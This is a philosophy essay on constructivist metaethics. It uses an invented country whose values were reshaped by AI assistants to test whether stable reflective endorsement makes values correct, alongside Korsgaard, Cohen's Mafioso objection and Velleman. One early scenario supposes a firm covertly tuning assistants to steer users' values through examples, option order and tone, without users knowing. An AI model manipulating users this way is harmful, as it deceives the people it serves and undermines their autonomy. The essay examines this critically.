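# Does Stable Endorsement Make Values Correct? Constructivist Metaethics and a Public Shaped by AI

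## The question and the ideas needed to ask it

Constructivism is a position in metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what moral judgements are about and what could make them true. Constructivists think some values are correct and others mistaken, but they deny that facts independent of us make them so. On their view, the correct values are those that survive reasoning from a practical standpoint, the point of view of someone who already values things and must decide what to do. Moral realists think some values are correct regardless of what anyone would endorse, even after ideal reflection. Philosophers mostly conduct this dispute in the abstract, but it has an odd consequence for a society in which something has changed people's values on a large scale, as an invented case illustrates.

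Suppose that over twenty years the citizens of a prosperous country get used to taking advice from AI assistants about work, money, family quarrels and how to vote. At the start most of them believe that grown children owe their ageing parents care in person, and that leaving one's home town for a better salary is slightly shameful. By the end most believe that good care is whatever keeps old people comfortable, whoever or whatever provides it, and that a home town has no claim on anybody. They have not drifted into this thoughtlessly. They have argued about it in schools and newspapers, read what their grandparents wrote, and asked themselves whether they want to be people who think this way. They do, and more reflection of the same kind would not change their minds. Their endorsement is stable. (Thoughtful people already differ about these values, so nothing turns on the new ones being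 obviously vile or obviously better.)

The citizens could have arrived here by several routes. Four matter:

- Open argument. The assistants lay out reasons in plain view. Citizens can check them, answer back or ask for the opposing case, and many do.
- Covert steering. The firm that runs the assistants wants a mobile workforce. It has tuned them to favour the new values through the choice of examples, the order of options and a warmer tone when a user leans the right way. Users have no idea.
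- Narrowing. Nobody is aiming at anything. The assistants suggest whatever similar users accepted before, so some ways of living come up less and less: the job close to home, the house with a room for a parent. After a while few citizens have met anyone who lives like that.
- Retraining. Developers keep retraining the assistants on citizens' conversations and ratings. Values that the assistants helped to produce become the standard for the next assistants, and each round strengthens them a little.

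According to constructivism, correct values are those that survive reflection from the practical standpoint. The citizens' new values survive it, so constructivism implies that they are correct. This conclusion doesn't depend on how the citizens came to hold these values, so it applies to covert steering as well as to open argument. Most people will want to resist that result. A realist can easily do so by saying that the citizens may all be wrong, but it is much less clear what a constructivist can say.

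### Correct because endorsed, or endorsed because correct

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Walden (2015), in *The Euthyphro Dilemma*, generalises the question to any property and any class of valuers. In the invented country, the question is whether the citizens approve of handing over the care of their parents because there is nothing wrong with it, or whether there is nothing wrong with it because they approve. Realists hold that endorsement, when it goes well, responds to something that was already true. The constructivist Sharon Street holds the opposite view: "Things are valuable ultimately because we value them, not the other way around" (quoted in Greif, 2025, *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*).

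The "because" in that line means that one fact holds *in virtue of* another, not that one causes the other. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, sets out Street's definitions of realism and antirealism in terms of this relation and insists on keeping it apart from causation. Normative realism is the view that at least some normative facts (facts about reasons, value or what one ought to do) hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, such as desires, approval and judgements about reasons. Antirealism is the denial of this. The invented case needs the same separation between causation and dependence. The assistants cause the citizens to value certain things, and on a constructivist view, the valuing then makes those things valuable. Whoever controls the causes of people's valuing therefore seems to get indirect control over what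 is right, even if a machine cannot make something right by recommending it.

Berker also points out that a view need not be constructivist just because it makes what is right depend on what people want. A preference utilitarian thinks that the right act is whichever best satisfies everyone's preferences, so what is right in the invented country would change as its people's preferences changed. But the preference utilitarian may hold that preferences matter whether or not anybody thinks so, and that would be a form of realism, though one that gives unusual weight to what people want. Constructivists and realists disagree about what ultimately explains why an act is right.

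Southwood's *Constructivism About Reasons* uses a gambling example from John Rawls, the political philosopher behind modern constructivism, to introduce the idea that a result can be correct merely because of how people reached it. If several people make a series of fair bets, voluntarily and without cheating, then the final distribution of cash is fair, whatever it is. There is no separate standard of who ought to have won. Rawls called this pure procedural justice, and on a common reading constructivism extends the model to a whole class of normative truths. But a gambler who loses to loaded dice has a complaint, because the fairness of the outcome depended on the fairness of the bets. Constructivists therefore need an equivalent of "fair bets" for reflection. Covert steering of citizens' values looks a good deal like loaded dice, but constructivists have to explain what makes it so without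 appealing to an independent fact about which values the citizens ought to have ended up with.

Walden thinks people make two demands of morality. They want it to be "humane", rooted in human life and within human reach, and they want it to be "aspirational", something better than their own parochial opinions. Constructivism's appeal is that it seems to meet the first demand, and its drawback is that it seems to fail the second, while realism seems to have the opposite problem. The aspirational demand is especially hard to meet for a public shaped by AI, because its opinions are parochial in a new way, fitted to the assistants it happened to have. Walden proposes a constructivism whose procedure never finishes, so there is always something beyond what people currently accept. If this is right, even an endorsement that looks stable is never quite final.

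Some constructivists describe themselves as realists. Christine Korsgaard, the leading Kantian among them, holds that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them, and she calls this position "procedural realism". She calls the opposing view, that the procedures are correct because they track independent moral facts, "substantive realism" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Constructivism in Metaethics*, 2011). Here, "moral realism" means only the substantive kind.

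### Rawls, and how much is constructed

The term "constructivism" entered moral theory with three lectures that Rawls published in 1980 as "Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory". Citizens of a democracy disagree deeply about morality and religion, and if each side claims to have the independent moral truth, the debate ends with each accusing the other of failing to see it. Rawls proposed to look instead for principles that people could agree on given how they understand themselves and their society. To find them, he used the original position, an imagined choice in which representatives of the citizens pick principles of justice without knowing whom they represent. Rawls wrote that "there are no moral facts" apart from this procedure, so the choosers are not detecting facts about justice that already exist.

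Scholars still dispute how far Rawls meant this. Jezzi (2016), in *Rawls on Kantian Constructivism*, notes that the lectures set out the position without defending it, and that Rawls preferred to call the principles "most reasonable for us" rather than true. Jezzi argues that the best reading nonetheless involves moral truths that depend on what people would choose or agree to.

*Expressivism and Constructivism* (Lenman 2012) quotes at length a passage from Rawls that matters more for an AI-shaped public. Rawls says that a conception of justice is justified by its fit with our deeper understanding of ourselves, "given our history and the traditions embedded in our public life". He was thinking of the history of constitutional democracy, but the invented country's history also includes twenty years of advice from AI assistants.

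Rawls did not think that everything was up for construction. By 1993, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Political Philosophy* (2024) sets out, Rawls was explicit that the procedure needs material to start from, including an ideal of citizens as free and equal and an ideal of society as fair cooperation. This makes Rawls a restricted constructivist, someone who holds that reasoning of the right kind settles one class of normative truths and who takes others as given. For Rawls the class is social justice. For T. M. Scanlon it is what we owe to each other, which depends on the principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Thoroughgoing constructivists, Korsgaard and Street above all, make the same claim about every reason for action there is. (Southwood's terms for the two are "local" and "global".)

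A 2013 seminar handout, *Applications in Metaethics*, makes a good case that restricted and thoroughgoing constructivism differ in more than scope. A restricted constructivist tests the judgements in question against further judgements that must be correct. A thoroughgoing constructivist tests each of a person's judgements against the rest of that person's judgements, which need not be correct because there is nothing yet for them to be correct about. Greif reports that Street objects to the restricted views because they leave some reasons unconstructed and so need another theory to explain where those reasons come from.

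That complaint is fair, but the unconstructed part is useful when somebody has been tampering with people's values. A Rawlsian can judge the invented country's institutions by whether they treat citizens as free and equal, and covert steering by an employer plainly does not. The assistants cannot directly alter that ideal by making people stop caring about it, though they might weaken it over time if its standing depends on the public's self-understanding, as the 1980 lectures suggest. But Rawls's theory does not cover much of what changed, such as whether a daughter should nurse her father herself, which is hardly a question about the basic structure of society. Thoroughgoing constructivism does cover that question, but it exempts no value from the test, so any value a citizen could use to criticise the new outlook may be one that the assistants have already influenced. The argument from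 stable endorsement is therefore strongest against the most ambitious form of the theory.

### Three claims about endorsement

People who say that a society's considered values deserve respect may mean that the society's endorsement makes those values correct, that it is evidence that they are correct, or that it gives the society a right to be governed by them. The argument about the invented country depends on the first claim.

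Philosophers call the method of adjusting one's principles and particular judgements until they fit together "reflective equilibrium". Many realists use it because they think that judgements which survive it are more likely to be true. In a passage Lenman quotes, Street writes that surviving such scrutiny is not just a sign that a judgement is correct but "what it is for that judgement to be correct". Scanlon accepts the method but rejects this further claim. He argues that reaching equilibrium requires a series of judgements about reasons, and that the result is worth something only if those judgements are sound, so the process cannot also explain what it is for them to be sound. Lenman rightly thinks this is a powerful objection. It shows at least that constructivists must explain what happens when the process relies on poor judgements.

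The two claims differ on why the causes of an endorsement matter. If endorsement is only evidence that values are correct, its history matters as the history of any evidence does. A million citizens who agree because one firm adjusted their assistants are a bit like a million copies of one newspaper, and a realist can discount their agreement without any special theory. But if endorsement makes values correct, there is no further fact for it to be good or bad evidence of. A constructivist who wants to discount the steered citizens' values must therefore find a fault in the endorsement itself that keeps it from being the kind that counts.

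The claim about a right to be governed belongs to political philosophy. A law can bind people because of where it came from. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on political constructivism, most motorists accept that a local speed limit bears on how they should drive, and they accept this because of the limit's source. A realist can consistently say that the citizens have a right to run their country by their new values and that those values are wrong. A government might also impose correct values on people in a way it had no right to. Even if outsiders should not interfere with the invented country, its people could still be wrong about their parents.

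### Which endorsement, and whose

Hardly anyone thinks that whatever people actually value is correct. According to Sebo (2009), in *What is Constructivism?*, most constructivists appeal to idealized attitudes, the ones people would have if they were better informed or more consistent. People's actual values can therefore be mistaken even if there are no independent moral facts. Greif explains that on Street's version, people can be wrong about their reasons because they have ordinary facts wrong or because they hold a value that conflicts with their other values. Suppose that the care services in the invented country neglect residents as soon as visitors leave. The citizens' confidence in the services is then mistaken by their own standards, however long they have thought about it.

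The argument therefore requires the citizens' endorsement to be idealized, meaning that they would still endorse the new values if they had the relevant facts and had removed the conflicts among their commitments. Holding debates and coming out satisfied is not enough. The case stipulates that the endorsement is idealized, though no real society could be sure that its own was. Sebo thinks constructivists have trouble specifying how demanding the idealization should be without bringing in values of their own, such as the value of knowledge.

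Street's theory also concerns individuals rather than a public. What counts as a reason for someone depends on that person's other judgements. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, calls this subjectivist, but adds that constructivists are subjectivist to different degrees. A woman in the invented country might still believe that she must look after her father herself, and this belief might fit everything else she cares about. On Street's view she is not mistaken, even though nine in ten of her neighbours think otherwise. Strictly speaking, "the public's values are correct" could then only be shorthand for separate truths about many people, with exceptions.

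Other forms of constructivism have implications for the public as a whole. Sebo counts cultural relativism as constructivist because it makes a person's duties depend on what their culture values, though Sebo grants that most philosophers would define constructivism more narrowly. A cultural relativist would tell the woman that she is wrong, and that she became wrong at some point in the twenty years without changing any of her views. Rawls requires a point of view that everyone can accept, so on questions of justice her objection would at least need an answer. And if Kantians such as Korsgaard are right that some moral requirements follow from every practical standpoint, those requirements don't depend on how many people hold a view, because they bind the woman, her neighbours and the people who ran the assistants alike.

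## Korsgaard's test of reflective endorsement

*The Sources of Normativity* (Korsgaard 1992) gives the best-known argument that some moral requirements follow from every practical standpoint. Korsgaard first presented it as lectures in Cambridge, and a longer version appeared as a book in 1996. Morality sometimes requires people to give up what they most want, or even to die, and anyone who faces such a demand may ask why she should comply. Korsgaard calls this the normative question, and her argument starts from it. A history of how human beings came to be moral doesn't answer the question, and Korsgaard thinks that realism doesn't either. If someone doubts that she must do such a terrible thing, a realist can assure her that it is a fact that she must, but this only expresses a confidence that she has lost.

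### Learning where one's morality came from

Bernard Mandeville, an eighteenth-century satirist, wrote that politicians had invented virtue to keep people in line, though he denied that this made virtue unreal or not worth having. Korsgaard grants that this is a reasonable explanation of how moral practices arose, but she objects that our commitment to them "would not survive our belief that it was true", since few people would make a great sacrifice for a politician's convenience. This suggests a condition on endorsement: a person's commitment to a value must survive her learning the true explanation of why she has it. The condition can be stated without mentioning independent moral facts.

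Richards (2013), in *Can Adam Smith Answer the Normative Question?*, reports that philosophers commonly call this condition "transparency", and takes it to rule out any theory that traces the authority of morality to things outside our control, such as evolution or the conventions of a culture. That seems too strong, because one of the theories Korsgaard uses to illustrate survival is itself a natural history of morality. David Hume traced moral feeling to sympathy, our tendency to catch other people's pleasures and pains, and thought people who learned this would be rather pleased. He wrote that the moral sense "finds nothing but what is great and good in its rise and origin". He thought reason does less well, because the more we reason about whether reasoning leads to the truth, the less sure we become of anything.

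The condition therefore depends on how people would react to the explanation of their endorsement, whatever kind of cause is involved. Suppose that a government wants to save money on nursing homes, and spends thirty years secretly paying novelists and film-makers to glorify daughters who nurse their parents. One daughter finds out, feels used, and no longer feels bound by the duty. Her earlier endorsement fails the condition, and would have failed even if she had never found out, because the condition concerns what would happen if she knew. Another daughter finds out and is just as angry with the government, but her endorsement passes because she still chooses to nurse her father, knowing by now what it means to him to have her there.

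The condition therefore excludes values that depend on concealment, which gives a constructivist something to say against covert steering. It doesn't exclude values whose origins people would excuse, and it has trouble with any influence thorough enough to shape what they would excuse. Francis Hutcheson, who influenced Hume, discussed a version of this problem. We approve of a moral sense that approves of benevolence, but a moral sense that approved of malice would presumably approve of itself too. Hutcheson replied that we can also judge a moral sense from the standpoint of benevolence or of self-interest, though never from outside all the standpoints we have. This helps if the influence has left some of those standpoints alone. But if the government had also taught the daughters that a state may form its citizens' characters in secret, they could read the whole file and nod. (Bernard Williams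 later devised a related test for cases in which power produces acceptance of itself.)

### From impulse to law

Hume applied his test to human nature as a whole, but Korsgaard thinks it can't stop there. She imagines a lawyer who has read Hume and whose client has died, leaving his fortune to medical research. The lawyer then finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew. Nobody would know if she destroyed it, but she would hate herself if she did. According to Hume, people disapprove of unjust acts because such acts tend to bring down the system of justice, and this secret one won't. Once the lawyer believes that, her disapproval seems unfounded to her in this case. The feeling may still be strong enough to stop her, but she would cure herself of it if she could. Korsgaard counts this as a failure, because the feeling has power over the lawyer but no authority.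 Reflection has to test each motive as it comes up, and Korsgaard argues that moral deliberation, as Kant understood it, consists in doing this.

Her argument then runs as follows:

1. Human beings can step back from their impulses, and while a person reflects she cannot act on an impulse unless she takes it to be a reason.
2. An impulse is a reason if she can will the maxim of acting on it as a law. (A maxim is an action together with the end it serves.)
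3. She does this willing as someone in particular, under some description by which she values herself.
4. What she has reason to do therefore depends on how she thinks of herself.
5. But she has to think of herself in some such way, because she is human and human beings need reasons in order to act. If she is to treat anything as a reason, she must value her own humanity.
6. She must also value humanity in everyone else.

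The idea that a reason must be fit to serve as a law comes from Kant's account of freedom. Nothing outside a free will can determine its choices, and Kant counts even the person's own desires as outside. A free will also can't choose for no reason, so it needs a law of its own. The only constraint on this law is that it must be a law. On Korsgaard's reading, Kant's categorical imperative imposes only this constraint, because it requires us to act only on a maxim that we can will as a law.

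She illustrates the test with an example from Plato's *Republic* about a borrowed weapon. Compare three maxims:

- I will keep my own weapon, because I want it.
- I will not give you back your weapon, because I want it.
- I will not give you back your weapon, because you have lost your mind and might hurt somebody.

Withholding someone else's weapon because one wants it is wrong, and the fault lies in how the action and the purpose fit together. Neither is wrong by itself, since withholding a weapon is right when its owner is mad, and wanting to have a weapon is harmless when it is one's own. Korsgaard compares this fit to the form of a house, which is the arrangement of walls and roof that keeps the weather out.

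Korsgaard doesn't spell out why nobody could will the bad maxim as a law. The natural explanation is that nobody would lend if people kept any borrowed thing they wanted. But an egoist needn't accept that this counts against him, because he can make it a law for himself alone to keep whatever benefits him. Korsgaard sees this difficulty and separates the categorical imperative, which requires only that the will have some law, from what she calls the moral law, which permits only maxims that all rational beings could agree to act on together in a workable system of cooperation. The borrower breaks the moral law, but nothing so far shows that he has to adopt it.

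The law a person gives herself depends on her practical identity, Korsgaard's term for a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. Most people have a jumble of these, such as daughter, nurse, Catholic and Scot. Each gives them reasons to act, and their obligations come from what each forbids. People express this when they say they couldn't live with themselves if they did a certain thing. Some identities matter so much to a person that she would rather die than lose them, and Korsgaard says these create unconditional obligations.

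If the argument stopped here, obligations would change whenever identities did. Korsgaard admits that "there is still an element of relativism in the system", and she finds it in whole societies as well as in individuals. For people who understood themselves as souls in the eyes of God, the forbidden thing was sin, and for a man whose identity was his reputation in a small social world, it was dishonour. Moral wrongness as we now understand it belongs to a world, brought about by the Enlightenment, in which people define themselves by their relation to humanity. So a public that came to think of itself differently would acquire different obligations, whatever had caused the change. G. A. Cohen's Mafioso, who lives sincerely by a code of honour and strength, raises the same problem for a single person. Korsgaard can solve this problem only if there is some identity that no agent can do without.

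### Valuing one's own humanity

Korsgaard's candidate is being human, meaning being a reflective animal that needs reasons in order to act. *Constitutivism and Transcendental Practical Philosophy* (Baiasu 2016) quotes a passage from her 1996 book where she observes that someone who falls in love with a Montague may decide that being a Capulet doesn't matter after all. Circumstances can call any particular identity into question. But a person must have some identity, because without one she would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Korsgaard infers that the reason for living up to one's particular identities comes from being human rather than from those identities themselves, and that someone who acts on this reason treats her humanity as something that matters.

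Korsgaard makes the same argument against communitarians, who complain that liberal theories ignore people's ties to particular communities. A communitarian who argues that life without such ties is meaningless is making a claim about what all human beings need, and he thinks it matters that they get it. He has therefore endorsed an identity wider than his own community. She concludes that nobody can act without valuing their own humanity, and that "Enlightenment morality is true".

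Several critics surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that something can be a condition of value without being valuable itself. A cure has value only because there is a disease to treat, but that doesn't make the disease valuable. Likewise, human beings might have no value even if nothing would have value without reflective human beings. Korsgaard replies that her principles are constitutive of rational activity, meaning that nothing counts as rational activity unless it meets them, just as nothing counts as a house unless it can serve as a shelter.

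The comparison with disease also leaves out part of Korsgaard's argument. People value a cure for the patient's sake. Korsgaard thinks that someone who keeps up an identity because she needs one is likewise acting for her own sake, and so takes herself to matter. But a person may never think of her identity this way. If somebody asks the loyal daughter why she nurses her father, she will probably say that he gets frightened at night. It would be odd, and a little chilling, if she said that she needs some practical identity and this is the one she has. Korsgaard believes that further reflection would lead the daughter to her own humanity, but it isn't clear why she couldn't reflect for as long as she liked and still give her father as the reason.

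Baiasu's interpretation raises a similar doubt, because it allows that a person can have the capacity for reflection, and be an agent, without valuing that capacity. If so, needing reasons does not by itself make human beings value their humanity. Baiasu thinks the argument needs more work, and that Korsgaard might have to accept some metaphysics she would rather avoid. Other critics suspect that she has assumed the worth of humanity, which would make her a realist on the point that matters most.

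Langton (2007) describes a woman, Maria, who values nothing, including herself. She feels superfluous and wonders whether her life is worth living. Langton asks whether someone like Maria has value "in herself". If people had value only because they could not help valuing themselves, it is hard to see where Maria's value would come from. Korsgaard could say that anyone who values their own humanity must also value Maria's, but then she needs to explain why valuing one's own humanity requires valuing other people's.

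### From one person to another

Korsgaard wants to show that I owe it to you to treat you well, and she thinks an appeal to consistency isn't enough. The appeal is that if my humanity turns my desires into reasons, then your humanity does the same for yours. Consistency can make me admit that your desires are reasons for you, just as mine are for me, and still "leave us eternally at odds". Even if the appeal worked, it would show that I owe it to myself, rather than to you, to treat you well.

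Korsgaard argues instead that reasons were never private. She models her argument on Ludwig Wittgenstein's case against a private language, one whose words refer to something that the speaker could not communicate to anyone. If a word meant only "whatever makes me feel like using this word", the speaker could never use it wrongly, so it would have no meaning. Korsgaard thinks that reasons similarly require someone to lay down a law and someone who might break it. The thinking self and the acting self can fill these roles within one person, but whatever one person can bind herself to, she can in principle bind others to as well. People who share a language can always affect each other's thoughts by speaking. If you hear someone call your name and walk on, you are slighting her. When a student asks for a meeting and the teacher suggests three o'clock tomorrow, Korsgaard thinks that they are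 reaching one decision together rather than announcing the results of two private calculations.

Her most important example is a man who is tormenting a stranger. The stranger asks how he would like it if someone did that to him. He can't hear this as mere noise. He realises that he would resent such treatment and would think that the other person was obliged to stop. Provided that he sees himself as one person among others, he must admit that he is obliged to stop too. (Korsgaard extends the point to animals, whose cries, she says, are no more mere noise than words are.)

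This is probably the weakest part of the argument. Understanding a reason isn't the same as sharing it. A chess player may understand why her opponent wants to exchange queens and avoid the exchange for that very reason, and a skilled torturer understands pleas for mercy. Korsgaard anticipates an egoist who objects that she has merely described how susceptible people are to one another's pressure, and she answers him with the example of the tormentor. But this answer works only if the tormentor sees himself as just one person among others. She thinks he must, because he hears the stranger's words as words. Her own example of the lawyer suggests otherwise. The lawyer might be unable to shake off her self-hatred, and Korsgaard held that this gave the feeling no authority, so it is hard to see why a voice should have authority just because people find it difficult to ignore.

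If the argument does work, though, some values are incorrect however stably a public endorses them. A public that regarded a class of people as worthless would be wrong by a standard implicit in its own capacity to act. But the argument would leave open whether many of a public's other values are correct. Korsgaard says little about the content of our obligations, and she doesn't claim that obligations to humanity always override those that come from narrower identities. The lectures don't settle, for example, whether a daughter should nurse her father herself.

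### Could someone decline to be an agent?

Constitutivist theories derive norms from the nature of agency. David Enoch objects to all such theories, and Ferrero (2009) sets out his objection and replies to it in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*. The rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play chess, and Enoch asks why agency should be any different. He imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but indifferent to whatever agency essentially involves. If a constitutivist tells the shmagent that it can't count as acting unless it follows certain principles, it can ask, "why should I be an agent?" A good answer would have to give it a reason that doesn't come from agency, but constitutivists were supposed to have explained all reasons for acting in terms of agency.

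Ferrero replies that agency is inescapable in a way that chess isn't. Anyone who plays chess, or does anything else deliberately, is exercising agency, and so is anyone deciding whether to play. A chess player can stop playing to consider whether the game is worth her time, but nobody can step outside agency to consider whether agency is worth it, because considering reasons is something that agents do. People can stop being agents, by falling asleep or killing themselves, but a person considering suicide is still weighing reasons. A creature that didn't care about reasons wouldn't be raising an objection even if it happened to utter the words of Enoch's argument.

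Enoch's fallback is that the shmagent might take part in agency half-heartedly and under protest. Ferrero points out that a person who goes through the motions of chess isn't really playing chess, but a person who pretends to be an agent is doing something only an agent can do.

Ferrero's reply succeeds against the objection as Enoch first put it, but it establishes less than Korsgaard needs. Ferrero defines agency as the capacity to act on reasons and to ask for and give them, and deliberately leaves open whether any substantive norms follow from that. An egoist has this capacity. If a constitutivist uses "agent" in a richer sense, so that only someone who values humanity counts, plenty of people get through life without being agents, and they can sensibly ask why they should become agents. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, agrees that it would be self-defeating for an agent to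 become a shmagent, but revives the objection by arguing that the usual reply overlooks shmagents who are considering whether to be agents. For a public whose values have changed, Leffler's objection matters less than the gap between the two senses of agency, because its members already ask one another for reasons and need to know how much that commits them to.

### O'Neill's more modest limit

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Onora O'Neill, another Kantian constructivist, does without idealized rational agents and without any argument that valuing humanity is a condition of valuing anything. She begins with the fact that there are many of us, that we depend on one another and can harm one another, and that neither instinct nor providence nor law coordinates us in advance. To reason together, people in this position must offer each other reasons that the others can follow.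 O'Neill concludes that a group cannot consistently adopt a principle if acting on it would destroy or weaken some member's agency, which rules out principles of harming, coercing and deceiving others.

O'Neill's requirement concerns the principles that others could adopt, so a public can't meet it just by being unanimous. Mandeville's politicians clearly violate it, because their principle of telling people whatever will keep them obedient works only as long as their audience doesn't share it. O'Neill and Korsgaard object to the same thing in this case, but not in every case. The loyal daughter's commitment to nursing her father survived her discovery of the government's campaign, so it met Korsgaard's condition. The government still acted on a principle that it could not have shared with her. By O'Neill's requirement, what it did to her was wrong, but this doesn't imply that the value she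 ended up with is mistaken.

The requirement may not rule out every oppressive arrangement. Everyone in a caste society, including the people assigned to clean latrines, could follow the principle that people should keep to the work of their station. O'Neill could answer that this principle undermines the latrine cleaners' agency, but she would need an account of what agency requires, and the bare idea that others must be able to follow a principle doesn't provide one. She accepts that many moral questions call for substantive argument of this kind, and she thinks that people learn what reason requires by submitting their claims to free and critical debate. A society that excludes the latrine cleaners from that debate loses the criticism of the people best placed to correct it.

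The requirement does not settle some other questions. For example, everyone could follow either the principle that people should nurse their parents themselves or the principle that any competent carer will do. A public that replaces the stricter principle with the looser one violates none of O'Neill's requirements, but anyone who deceives it into making the change does violate one.

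## The Mafioso objection and the replies to it

Korsgaard lets people's obligations vary with how they see themselves, and relies on the argument about humanity to limit the variation. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen attacked this position in a commentary in the 1996 book version of her lectures. His example is a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. Suppose the Mafioso's cousin has talked to the police, and the code requires the cousin's death. The Mafioso has been fond of his cousin since they were boys, and is tempted to put him on a train and tell everyone that he got away. But he couldn't live with himself if he did, so he steels himself and shoots his cousin.

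This is uncomfortably close to Korsgaard's own picture of a person doing her duty. The objection runs:

1. If a person reflectively endorses a practical identity, and refusing to do something would betray that identity, then he has an obligation to do it.
2. The Mafioso reflectively endorses his identity as a man of honour.
3. Sparing his cousin would betray that identity.
4. Therefore, he has an obligation to kill his cousin.

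Few people can accept the conclusion. The third premise is hard to dispute and the second seems true of the man in the example, so the first premise, that endorsing an identity is enough to create an obligation, seems the most doubtful.

Cohen also doubted that obligations always depend on identity. Downing's *A Sellarsian 'Self' & Kantian Sources of Obligations* quotes him as saying that he could give nothing to the distant dying, feel bad about it and still be entirely himself. He might even think, "how typical of me, to be so bloody selfish". Downing replies that someone annoyed at his own selfishness is disowning it, and so is defending his identity. That may be right about Cohen, but the Mafioso disowns his tenderness in the same way.

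### Korsgaard's reply

Korsgaard could have denied the first premise by saying that only identities compatible with morality create obligations, so the Mafioso would merely feel obligated. She calls this the "easy way out" and declines to take it in a reply that Velleman quotes at length in *Self to Self* (2020). She writes that the Mafioso's obligations are in a sense real, "not just psychologically but normatively", because "it is the endorsement that does the normative work". But she thinks further reflection would lead him to give up the role. If he asked why strength and honour should matter even when he is tempted to ignore them, he would find that they matter only because his humanity does, and that he must therefore value everyone's humanity. So she accepts the conclusion, at least for now, and holds that the second premise is true only because he hasn't finished reflecting.

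Her willingness to call the obligation real makes more sense in light of another of Cohen's complaints. He objected that a law a person makes for himself cannot bind him very tightly, because he can unmake it, and there is "not much 'must' in a 'must' that you can readily get rid of". Korsgaard answered that people need a reason to change their minds. Someone who changed his mind with every impulse wouldn't really have a mind to change, only a series of impulses. Velleman finds this answer insufficient by itself, because if adopting a principle is enough to create reasons, anyone who wants a reason to drop a commitment can adopt a principle that supplies one. But on Korsgaard's theory a person's reasons also depend on his impulses, which he can't choose at the moment of acting. He can revise his principles only on the basis of impulses and principles he already has, so becoming someone with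 different reasons takes time.

This answers the complaint that people can repeal the laws they make for themselves, but it makes the Mafioso harder to deal with. Whatever keeps a nurse from abandoning her duties at the end of a long shift will also keep the Mafioso from abandoning his code when his cousin begs.

Critics find the admission damaging because Korsgaard set out to explain the authority of morality. If the order to shoot a cousin has this authority too, she has explained the authority of any sincerely held code. O'Shea, in *A Law of One's Own*, argues that reflective endorsement isn't enough to justify an identity if there are too few rational constraints on what to endorse. Korsgaard thinks the Mafioso is already committed to humanity without realising it but, as Velleman points out, she doesn't say that this commitment cancels his duties to the mob before he discovers it. If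 he never discovers it, he has real obligations to kill people throughout his career.

The claim that the Mafioso would give up his role is unproved, and Korsgaard herself makes it conditional on whether "my other arguments go through". Brown, in *Kantian Constructivism and the Normativity of Practical Identities*, thinks they don't. Brown argues that people can rationally value being a soldier or a parent without first valuing their own rational agency, and that even if they must value it, they can rank their duties as soldiers or parents higher. Cohen made a similar point about ranking. He identified with being Jewish and with being a Fellow of an Oxford college, and saw nothing in the idea of practical identity that would make such particular loyalties give way to principles.

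Downing answers that a person can drop any particular identity but cannot stop being a free agent, so the identity of free agent must win in a conflict. But the Mafioso exercises his free agency when he shoots his cousin, and it would take a further argument to show that he also betrays it. On Korsgaard's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, he cannot justify his conduct on universal principles and so fails as a rational agent. Yet he could sincerely hold that anyone who informs on his family should die, himself included. That principle is universal in form, but its content is wrong.

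### Velleman's concessive reading

In his essay "Willing the Law", Velleman argues that Korsgaard has arrived at a theory more modest than Kant's and easier to defend. Kant thought that a person who does wrong is irrational, and that the wrong act is itself irrational because the balance of reasons always favours doing right. Velleman keeps only the claim about the person, and calls the result "concessive Kantianism".

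Velleman introduces it with an example from Bernard Williams. A man treats his wife badly, and when people tell him to be nicer to her, he says he doesn't care. An orthodox Kantian would say that the man has plenty of reasons to be nicer but fails to see them. Velleman is willing to grant that the man has none, but asks why he is then still married to her. Something must give him a reason to stay with a woman he treats as an enemy. He therefore has two projects, each of which gives him reason to abandon the other. He may be very good at weighing his reasons, but it is irrational for him to remain so conflicted.

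Velleman compares reasoning to solving simultaneous equations, which sometimes have no solution. When the evidence on a factual question conflicts, the investigator is merely unlucky, because the evidence depends on what the world is like. But someone whose projects conflict can change his life, so it is fair to criticise him for the reasons he has, even though he can't change them overnight.

On this account, the Mafioso has genuine reasons to shoot his cousin. His humanity also gives him reasons to stop being a Mafioso, but these count against the shooting only indirectly. In Kant's own theory they would count against it directly, because choosing to kill includes willing a general principle of killing, and Kant thinks that willing such a principle involves a contradiction. But Korsgaard's Mafioso adopted his principle years ago and doesn't need to will it again when he decides to shoot,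 so the contradiction no longer rules out his choice.

Velleman thinks the killing is still wrong, because morality requires people to act only on reasons they could rationally have. He can therefore accept all of Cohen's premises, provided that "obligation" in the conclusion means only that the man's own reasons favour killing. But he denies that this makes the killing morally acceptable or the killer rational.

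The man might also drop the gun and walk away. Given his commitments, even thinking about this would be disloyal, so on balance his reasons count against it. But he could pretend for a moment that he is only a human being deciding what to be, and then find that he doesn't want to go back. Velleman calls this "an irrational leap to a greater rationality". This is a believable account of how a person might leave a life that all his existing loyalties support.

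However, the charge that the Mafioso is irrational depends on the same disputed argument as Korsgaard's reply. The husband's projects conflict whatever one thinks about the value of humanity, but the Mafioso's conflict only if he is inescapably committed to valuing humanity. If he isn't, he may face no conflict, and Velleman would have to concede that the man is as rational as his act.

### Whether he has reflected enough

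Mitchell-Yellin (2016), in *Deep Reflection*, thinks Kantians needn't concede anything. He argues that Cohen and Velleman both overlook the possibility that people act immorally because they haven't reflected enough. This amounts to denying the second premise. The Mafioso approves of his role, but he hasn't reflected deeply enough for his approval to be the kind of endorsement that creates obligations. Mitchell-Yellin draws on an early paper of Korsgaard's about practical reason. In her work from that period, she allowed that people can be irrationally insensitive to reasons that apply to them. The Mafioso may therefore have conclusive reasons to spare his cousin but fail to respond to them. Mitchell-Yellin also accuses Velleman of reading his own account of agency into Korsgaard's.

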